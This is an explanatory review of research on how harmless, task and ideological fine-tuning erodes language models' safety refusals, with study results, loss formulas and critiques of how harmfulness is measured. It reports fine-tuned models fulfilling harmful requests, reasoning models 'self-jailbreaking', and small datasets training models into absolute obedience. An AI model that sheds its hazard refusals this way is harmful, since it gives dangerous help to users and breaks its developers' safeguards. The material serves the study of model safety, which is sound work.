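# How harmless and ideological fine-tuning weakens a language model's safety refusals

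## What safety refusals are and what fine-tuning changes

A safety refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request, such as one for working malware, because fulfilling it could cause serious harm. Developers train models to refuse such requests before releasing them. Many other people then fine-tune the released models, which means training them further, to make them better at some job or to make them express certain opinions or values. Qi, Zeng and colleagues first showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful and nobody wanted that result.

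### From base model to aligned model

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, not to refuse requests. Given a question about building a bomb, it continues the text with whatever its training documents make likely, which may be an answer, a list of similar questions or an argument on a forum. An aligned model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

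Most developers publish little about the steps in between, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the whole training process for models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens of text selected to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. Some of that selected text already consists of instructions with answers, so the line between a base model and an aligned one is not perfectly sharp.

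Three further stages produce the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before it answers. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage used about 2.27 million prompts, of which about 90,000, or 4%, came from safety datasets. The second is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It used 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them from safety datasets. The last is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Its roughly 100,000 prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the team's safety tests still rose, from 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 67.7 after preference training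 and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, all the post-training took about 9 days, compared with about 47 days for everything before it.

Refusal training was therefore a small share of a fairly short phase. This is only one open model, and companies with large safety teams may well spend more on refusal training. But their models probably also learn to refuse late in training, from far less data than they use to learn everything else.

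Alignment training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The model has no internal list of forbidden topics that it checks before answering. A company may filter inputs and outputs with separate programs, but these are not included when someone downloads the model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and alignment training makes the opening words of a refusal very probable after a harmful request. The weights that produce these probabilities also produce the model's grammar and arithmetic.

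Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weights that controls only safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, then tested the effect of further training along those directions. Training on mathematics problems improved mathematics more along these directions than along random ones, and training on harmful answers likewise increased harmfulness more along them. The directions were effective for changing the model's behaviour in general, and the researchers found no linear subspace (set of directions) specific to safety.

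Alignment also does not remove what the base model learned. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as a routing problem. In its account, pretraining leaves general knowledge and representations of harmful content in the same weights, and alignment trains the model to route the harmful representations to a refusal instead of an answer. If the routing fails, the model can still produce the harmful answer.

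### What the training objective rewards

Supervised fine-tuning is the commonest way to adapt a model, and its objective is short enough to write out. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, a dataset has $m$ examples. Each consists of a system prompt $s_i$ (the operator's standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. The aligned model starts with weights $\theta$, and training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that solves

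$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer after seeing the prompt. Its negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. This is the negative log-likelihood loss. Because a model writes one token at a time, the loss for an answer is a sum over its tokens:

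$$-\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) = -\sum_{t} \log p\left(a_{i,t} \mid s_i, u_i, a_{i,<t}\right)$$

where $a_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer that come before token $t$. A target token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training works out, for a small batch of examples at a time, how a slight change to each weight would lower the total, and makes that change.

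Now suppose the dataset is ten thousand customer-service conversations. Every term in the sum concerns the answer to a customer. None involves a request for malware, so the loss doesn't rise if the model starts to fulfil such requests. Two updates that fit the conversations equally well have the same loss, even if one preserves every refusal and the other removes them all. Guo and colleagues accordingly define a benign dataset as one with no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal.

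The fine-tuning objective neither penalizes refusals nor rewards the model for keeping them. Refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so an update may weaken them or leave them intact, and experiments are needed to find out which. A developer who wants the objective to reward refusing has to add training examples in which a harmful request meets a refusal.

Much fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, thin matrices of rank 8 have about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number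 of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This is a large part of why individuals can afford to fine-tune. Refusals can still change while $W_0$ is frozen, because the model's answers depend on the sum, and $B$ and $A$ are trained on the same loss given above.

Preference training uses comparisons instead of single target answers. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human ratings. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss for it is

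$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method penalizes moving away from that copy. Lowering the loss makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to the copy. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

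The loss compares the model with its frozen copy only on the prompts in the dataset, so the comparison doesn't directly protect refusals on other prompts. If all the pairs are about tax policy, the loss doesn't measure changes in how the model responds to requests for malware. Training on a dataset that marks evasive answers as rejected also lowers the probability that the model declines, at least on the dataset's own prompts.

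### Hazard refusals and opinion avoidance

That last case matters because models decline for more than one reason. If a model declines to write a program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom, that is a hazard refusal, because fulfilling the request could cause serious harm. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and the model replies that it takes no side and lists the arguments, that is opinion avoidance. An answer would harm nobody, but the developer has decided, for reasons of neutrality, reputation or law, that the model should not give one. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) similarly distinguishes refusals caused by safety guardrails from those caused by political filtering, and treats the political ones as a subset of refusals in general.

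Developers adjust opinion avoidance as a matter of product policy. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Meta says that Llama 4 refuses on debated political and social topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Models can also be politically reticent without refusing. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found some of them significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression.

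Ideological fine-tuning customizes a model's politics. Someone doing it wants to change the model's opinion avoidance, or the opinions it expresses, but keep its hazard refusals. It is one kind of value fine-tuning, which is any further training meant to make a model express chosen values or character traits. Opinion avoidance and hazard refusals may not be cleanly separate inside a model, however. They often use the same words, and a model that learns to stop saying it cannot help with one subject may learn to stop saying it about others. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that the internal representations of political sensitivity and danger were nearly unrelated in models from three developers but closely coupled in those from a fourth, so the degree of separation may differ from model to model.

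### Who fine-tunes, and why the loss can go unnoticed

Some people who fine-tune models are customers of the large AI companies. They upload a dataset, the company trains a private copy of its model on it, and the customer uses the copy without having access to the weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that, by January 2024, offered a way to fine-tune their models or had announced one.

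Everyone else works from open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download and change. They include companies building products, academic researchers, and hobbyists who share their results. Most of the sharing happens on the website Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its open Qwen models alone have more than 300,000 derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a lower figure from Hugging Face of 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face's own site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

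Such counts can include compressed copies and merged models, which involve no new training, so they overstate the amount of fine-tuning. Still, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models made by supervised fine-tuning, more than to any other kind of derivation. In a January 2026 census, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found 2,688 separate fine-tuned models and LoRA-style add-ons derived from just four small base models.

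Few people who fine-tune a model intend to weaken its refusals, and those who do so by accident are unlikely to notice, because they test what they trained for. A team that builds a mathematics tutor checks whether it solves problems, and its pupils mostly ask about mathematics, so the lost refusals only show when somebody makes a harmful request. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose builder trusts the original model's alignment and takes no precautions of their own. The first sign of trouble may then be a harmful answer to a student. Henderson and colleagues therefore advised companies to tell their fine-tuning customers that the original guardrails may not survive.

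The same gap appears in political fine-tuning by a well-resourced company. The AI search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity reports two kinds of test on the model card for the resulting model, *R1 1776* (the page that describes a model to people who may download it). One used more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects to see whether the model still evaded them. The other used standard benchmarks and found mathematics and reasoning on a par with the original. The card lists no test of requests for malware or weapons, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model kept all its original hazard refusals.

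Cards for lesser-known models often contain even less information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that as people fine-tune one model from another, the cards get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of an already fine-tuned model may therefore not see what the original developer wrote about safety.

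To check whether a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning, a tester sends it a fixed list of such requests and records the replies. A judge, usually another language model with a written scoring guide, decides whether each reply fulfils the request. The result is usually reported as a harmfulness rate, which is the share of the harmful requests that the judge scored as fulfilled.

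Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as harmful. Other researchers, including Guo and colleagues, call a similar rate the attack success rate, although benign fine-tuning involves no attacker. Scoring rules differ between studies and automated judges make mistakes, so a rate of 20% in one study may not be equivalent to 20% in another.

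A model can also reach a harmfulness rate of zero by declining everything, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measures this by replacing the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones and counting how often the model still declines.

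## How much refusal is lost after fine-tuning on ordinary task data

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two leading chat models on popular harmless datasets and measured the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled before and after. That share rose in all five experiments, by about 12 to 26 percentage points. Tests on newer models have found changes ranging from a slight fall to a rise of more than 50 points. The differences seem to come partly from the models and partly from how people trained them, so no single figure describes how much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal.

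### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released openly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service but not download. They chose datasets that a well-meaning developer might use. Alpaca has about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 instruction-answer pairs written by people. LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about pictures. The researchers used it only on Llama-2, after attaching an image encoder, as developers do to make a text model accept images too.

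The researchers trained all of Llama-2's weights using the official recipe of one epoch (a single pass through the data), batches of 128 examples, and a learning rate of 0.00002, which sets the size of each change to the weights. OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of epochs. They gave each model the 330 harmful requests before and after training, using the same system prompt both times, so a change of prompt cannot explain the results.

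Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and fine-tuning on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly and from 0% to 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct. The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset has its own system prompt.

Llama-2 fulfilled one of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and 53 after it. Its average score on the judge's scale of 1 to 5 rose from 1.05 to 1.79. Most of that rise came from the 53 replies, which each scored 5. The other 277 must have averaged about 1.2, so nearly all of them were still harmless.

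Qi and colleagues distinguish three levels of risk in fine-tuning data, of which harmless data is the mildest. At the highest level, fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2. At the middle level, 10 examples with no harmful content trained the models to present themselves as absolutely obedient agents, and the rates rose as high as 87.3% and 72.1%.

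Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned on Alpaca with a higher learning rate (0.00005) and smaller batches (16, 32 and 64 examples). Both changes generally raised the harmfulness rate, possibly because larger and less stable updates push the model further from its original alignment. The rates above come from the official settings, so a developer who uses a higher learning rate or smaller batches could lose more of the model's refusals. Training for more epochs did not reliably raise the harmfulness rate. The researchers suspect that an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests, which would hide some of the loss of refusal.

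Among the 11 categories, refusals weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with all the harmless datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories thinly, or that the cause may lie in the pretraining text, but they did not test either explanation. If the first is right, a developer could protect a model in advance by adding refusal training where coverage is thin.

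### Newer open models

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) found almost no loss in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it with LoRA on Alpaca and on three small specialist datasets covering law (500 examples), cybersecurity (476) and electrical engineering (1,131). They then tested it on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark with its own classifier for scoring replies. The original model fulfilled 17.0% of the requests. The rate was still 17.0% after training on engineering, 17.5% after Alpaca or law, and 17.75% after cybersecurity, a rise of three requests.

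On a second set of 280 prompts, the rates stayed between 14.6% and 15.4%, compared with 15.0% for the original model. The tests could detect a real loss of refusal, because fine-tuning on two datasets, each with about 5,000 harmful examples, brought the HarmBench rate to 57.0% and 62.25%.

Pandey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that specialist data makes models more vulnerable. They base this mainly on tests in which an automated attack searches for wording that gets past the model's refusals. Averaged over three kinds of attack, the success rate rose from 18.8% to 20.4% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and to 21.7% after fine-tuning on law or cybersecurity data. The largest rise for any one attack was 5 points, or four of the test's 80 prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B, which the researchers tested with only one attack, no harmless dataset raised the rate by more than about 1 point.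 These differences are all increases, but they are small enough that chance could account for many of them.

Pandey and colleagues also trained the models only lightly, stopping each run once the loss fell to 1.3 so that the datasets would be comparable. A developer who needs good performance on a specialist task may train longer.

The same Llama 3.1 model did much worse in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which fine-tuned it for a full epoch on Dolly at a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the rate Pandey and colleagues used. The paper scores replies to Qi's 330 requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a harmless reply to 1 for a specific and useful harmful one. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.300, a substantial increase over the original. Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 0.204 and 0.224, so greater size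 did not prevent the loss. The two Llama 3.1 experiments also differed in data, LoRA settings and scoring, so it is unclear which difference was decisive. Together they show that a model can keep its refusals in one harmless fine-tuning run and lose some of them in another.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of runs, which gives a sense of the usual result. The team fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma on about 20,800 examples from one of two popular conversation datasets. They sent 235 of the resulting models the same 330 requests, and Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

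The results behind that average differed by model. Qwen became slightly safer and Llama barely changed, while Gemma was the only model whose average safety fell significantly. Mistral's safety varied the most from run to run. Mistral also had the least safety to lose, since only 55% of its replies were safe before fine-tuning, compared with 94% for Llama. Its developer describes no safety training.

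The effect on safety depended heavily on the fine-tuning technique. LoRA and IA³, a similar method that rescales some of the model's internal signals, mostly preserved or slightly improved safety. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which leave the model's weights unchanged and train artificial tokens that are added to the user's message, more often reduced it. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of 49,982 Hugging Face add-ons, and 48,007 of them used LoRA, so the milder results are more relevant to most people who use this kind of lightweight fine-tuning.

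Two of their findings differ from those of 2023. First, the learning rate and the number of epochs made little difference to safety, even though one learning rate was 50 times the other. However, the researchers excluded 10 models that failed to produce valid output, mostly after training at high learning rates or with particular combinations of method and data, and 19 more whose conversation had deteriorated badly. These exclusions may have hidden some of the effect of aggressive training. Second, the categories in which safety fell were different. It fell for fraud, as Qi and colleagues had found, but also for child abuse, adult content and privacy, and it rose for malware.

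Even Llama-2 can learn a new skill without losing its refusals. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained it with a form of LoRA on five narrow tasks, including writing database queries and summarizing chats. Its accuracy on the database task rose from 0% to 79%, while its harmfulness rate stayed below 1% on all five tasks. Mistral 7B's harmfulness rate started at 11.7% and ended between 9.6% and 21.3%, depending on the task.

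Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, report large losses of refusal in two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models on the same versions of Alpaca and Dolly as Qi and colleagues, which leave out safety-related questions. They then tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case, then kept rising or stayed high over five epochs of training. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed.

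The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions. If the researchers used the base versions, the models had no refusal training to lose, and the rise may reflect only the models learning to follow instructions.

Refusals may last better when a developer addresses safety during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares models made safer during pretraining with models that received only safety instruction tuning afterwards. Attack success rates were low for both at first. After further training on grade-school mathematics problems, they rose only slightly for the safety-pretrained models but much more for the others.

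Models that accept speech can lose far more of their refusals than most of the text models above. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training Kimi-Audio on harmless question-answering data raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark by 53.46 points. Its accuracy on a general reasoning test fell by only 5.30 points, so a breakdown of the model does not explain the increase. In the earlier LLaVA experiment, a model also lost refusals while training on more than text.

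### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before its final answer. Developers often produce one by training an existing model on harmless mathematics or programming problems. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open reasoning models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. Fewer than 5% of the requests succeeded with the original models, compared with 60% to 95% with the reasoning models developed from them.

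Those percentages look worse than they should next to the 2023 figures, because the studies defined success differently. A judge rated the final answers from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach set the threshold for success at 2, while Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s. Many of Yong and Bach's successes might not have counted under the stricter rule. But they used the same threshold before and after the reasoning training, so it does not easily explain the size of the jump.

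It also occurred in models trained on worked solutions, through reinforcement learning, or both. One series, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples. The models could still recognize harmful requests, correctly calling 95% to 99% of them unsafe when Yong and Bach asked whether each one was safe.

Reasoning models are safer when their developers include safety data in training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose training includes safety examples. On SORRY-Bench, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe, compared with 7.6% for the finished reasoning model and 3.9% for the finished model that answers directly. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4%, 15.3% and 9.8%. The reasoning model was less safe than the direct-answer model on both benchmarks, but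 the two also had different training data and objectives, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap.

Task training also did not weaken refusals in the final stage of Olmo 3's training, which was reinforcement learning without a separate safety category. Latif and colleagues found that this stage lowered the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, after preference training, the preceding stage, had raised it.

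Latif and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning from that of the training behind it by using Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes tested. The increase was largest in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8%, and smallest in the one with 8 billion, from 18.3% to 20.0%. Reasoning alone can therefore make a model somewhat less safe, but the much larger increases that Yong and Bach found are probably due more to the training.

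### Commercial fine-tuning services

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless text weakened refusals more in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was available only through OpenAI, than in Llama-2. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a later model, GPT-4o-mini, on Alpaca and Dolly. The fine-tuned model had a lower harmfulness rate than the original, even after five epochs.

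Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had built safeguards into the fine-tuning service, because the job's log recorded a safety evaluation. They could not tell whether the safeguards acted during training or when the model answered. The experiment therefore measures the model a customer received in mid-2025, and it can't show how Alpaca or Dolly would change GPT-4o-mini's weights without OpenAI's intervention. Partway through, OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, and they continued without the 10 benchmark questions on promoting political beliefs.

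The result is encouraging for customers of that service, but people who train open weights themselves get no such protection unless they add it.

### Which figures can be compared

The table shows either the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled or the share of replies that the judge classified as unsafe. Ranges cover several models, datasets or tasks.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Test set | Judge | Before | After |
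|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 330 requests | GPT-4, top score only | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 330 requests | GPT-4, top score only | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 330 requests | GPT-4, top score only | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 330 requests | GPT-4, top score only | 0.6% | 12.1% |
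| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 330 requests | GPT-4, top score only | 0% | 18.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Five narrow tasks | 700 questions from BeaverTails | Safety classifier | 0% | 0–0.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Five narrow tasks | 700 questions from BeaverTails | Safety classifier | 11.7% | 9.6–21.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Five narrow tasks | 700 questions from BeaverTails | Safety classifier | 4.6% | 3.7–4.5% |
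| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 400 requests from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Law, cybersecurity, engineering | 400 requests from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 17.0% | 17.0–17.75% |
| Taraghi and colleagues | Four models, 7–8B | Conversations | Qi's 330 requests | Llama Guard 2 | 6–45% | 2.6 points higher on average |
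| Yong and Bach | Reasoning models, 0.6–32B | Mathematics, code and other reasoning problems | 313 requests from StrongREJECT | Language model, threshold of 2 out of 5 | Under 5% | 60–95% |
| Fraser and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Alpaca, Dolly | SORRY-Bench | Fine-tuned Mistral | Not stated as a figure | Lower than before |

The safest comparison is between the "before" and "after" figures in a single row, because the test and the judge are the same. Rows from the same study can also be compared, though slightly less safely for Qi and colleagues, who used different system prompts for different datasets.

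Absolute rates are hard to compare across studies because the studies use different requests and judges. Llama 3.1 started at 17.0% and Llama-2 at 0.3%, but that does not show that Llama 3.1 is less safe. HarmBench includes requests for song lyrics and passages from copyrighted books, which have no category of their own among Qi's 11. Taraghi and colleagues used Qi's requests, but they judged the responses with Llama Guard 2, which applies a different standard from Qi's GPT-4 judge, where only responses given the top score count as harmful.

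Comparing the size of the changes is more reasonable, though still rough. Fine-tuning on Alpaca added 15.8 points for Llama-2 and 0.5 for Llama 3.1, and differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The cause could be better safety training in the newer model, or it could equally be the fine-tuning method, since Qi and colleagues trained every weight for a full epoch, while Pandey and colleagues used LoRA and stopped early. Testing both models with both methods would help settle this. Most of the open models here have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so these figures are a weak guide to how much refusal the largest current models would lose.

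## How the loss is measured and when the measurement misleads

To measure a harmfulness rate, a tester chooses a saved version of the model, a list of harmful requests, settings for generating the replies, a judge, and a rule for what counts as harmful. Most of these choices can shift the rate by several percentage points. Switching judges has shifted it by more than 20 points, about as much as harmless fine-tuning did in the 2023 experiments. Even comparing one model before and after training can mislead if the training changed how the model writes.

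### When in training the test takes place

Fine-tuning usually produces several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. With four LoRA settings and five epochs per run, this produced 400 checkpoints. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks and judged the responses mainly with Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3.

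Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were close to their original rates and Qwen 4B was below its original rate. Only Llama 1B had become more harmful on average. The researchers do not know why the models recovered. Accuracy on the training task was generally highest at the end, so a developer would probably use the last checkpoint. A study that stops after one epoch may therefore overstate the loss in the models that people release.

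The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 3 marked as harmful. For each fine-tuned model, it uses the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the training task.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
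| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small. Mistakes by the judge, discussed below, probably account for much of the two very high rates after multiple-choice training.

### The harmful requests

Most lists of harmful requests are short. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual length at 100 to 500 prompts and cites studies that used as few as 40. If a model fulfils 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Likewise, a rate of 16% on Qi's 330 requests is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Llama-2's rise after training on Alpaca is too large to be due to chance, but a change of two or three points in a single model could be.

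The choice of test requests can also reverse the conclusion. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 8B on mathematics, its harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench, but above it on 500 requests from another collection, BeaverTails, that the team had selected as clearly harmful. The BeaverTails result is more worrying for hazard refusals, because SORRY-Bench also covers requests that many developers allow.

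*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 10 requests for each of 44 categories, from terrorism to legal advice. The researchers expected users of the benchmark to ignore any categories they consider acceptable. Most of the 56 models tested gave legal advice, while Gemini 1.5 Flash always refused. GPT-4o answered most questions about adult topics, which earlier GPT models had mostly declined, but OpenAI's published policy by then allowed such answers. A higher overall compliance rate can therefore reflect a deliberate policy change.

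The share of requests a model fulfills also depends on their wording and language. When Xie and colleagues rephrased their requests as questions, Mistral 7B's fulfillment rate fell by 13 percentage points. Llama 3 8B's rate rose by 27 to 38 points when they translated the requests into Marathi, Tamil or Malayalam. Most tests of fine-tuned models use only English, so they could miss a loss of refusal in other languages.

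### Generation settings and chance

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers usually test at zero, while chatbot users generally get replies with some randomness. A model can look safe at zero and still produce harmful replies fairly often in normal use.

Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models always had a higher average harmfulness rate at 0.7, while temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. The widest gap between runs was nine points, for Llama trained on Dolly. Someone comparing two remedies with one training run each could easily mistake a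 difference of that size for a real improvement.

Repeating the test on the same model also changed its score, and scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one run and wrote a xenophobic attack in another.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation in four released models that had no further fine-tuning. Each model responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Some verdicts changed even at temperature zero, partly because of small differences in the computer's arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

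Many of these changes should cancel out in an average over 876 requests, but they matter more in a short list. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, one reply per request was enough because it matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 90.3%, and three replies per request raised it only to about 95%.

The format of the prompt can have a larger effect. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, and Xie and colleagues found that leaving them out raised the fulfilment rates of Llama 2 and Gemma by 7 to 30 points but did not affect Llama 3. If a developer fine-tunes and tests a model with a new prompt format but tests the original with the old one, the difference between the two scores includes the effect of the format.

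### The judge

Xie and colleagues labeled 7,040 replies by hand and used 4,400 of them to test automated judges. They measured each judge's agreement with the hand labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 100% when the two always match. GPT-4o scored 78.9%, and a small Mistral model they trained on the remaining labels scored 81.0%. The HarmBench classifier, which Pandey and colleagues used, scored 52.5%. Llama Guard 2, which Taraghi and colleagues used, scored 39.0%, barely above the 37.3% for a search for typical refusal phrases.

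Those low scores do not all reflect mistakes, because the two measures differ somewhat. The human labels recorded whether a reply fulfilled the request, while Llama Guard detects unsafe content.

An imperfect judge can still allow a fair comparison before and after training if it makes the same mistakes on every model, but Beyer and colleagues found that judges are not this consistent. They ran the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT judge on about 5.3 million replies. The gap between the two judges' success rates depended on which model had written the replies, and it reached 24%. The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

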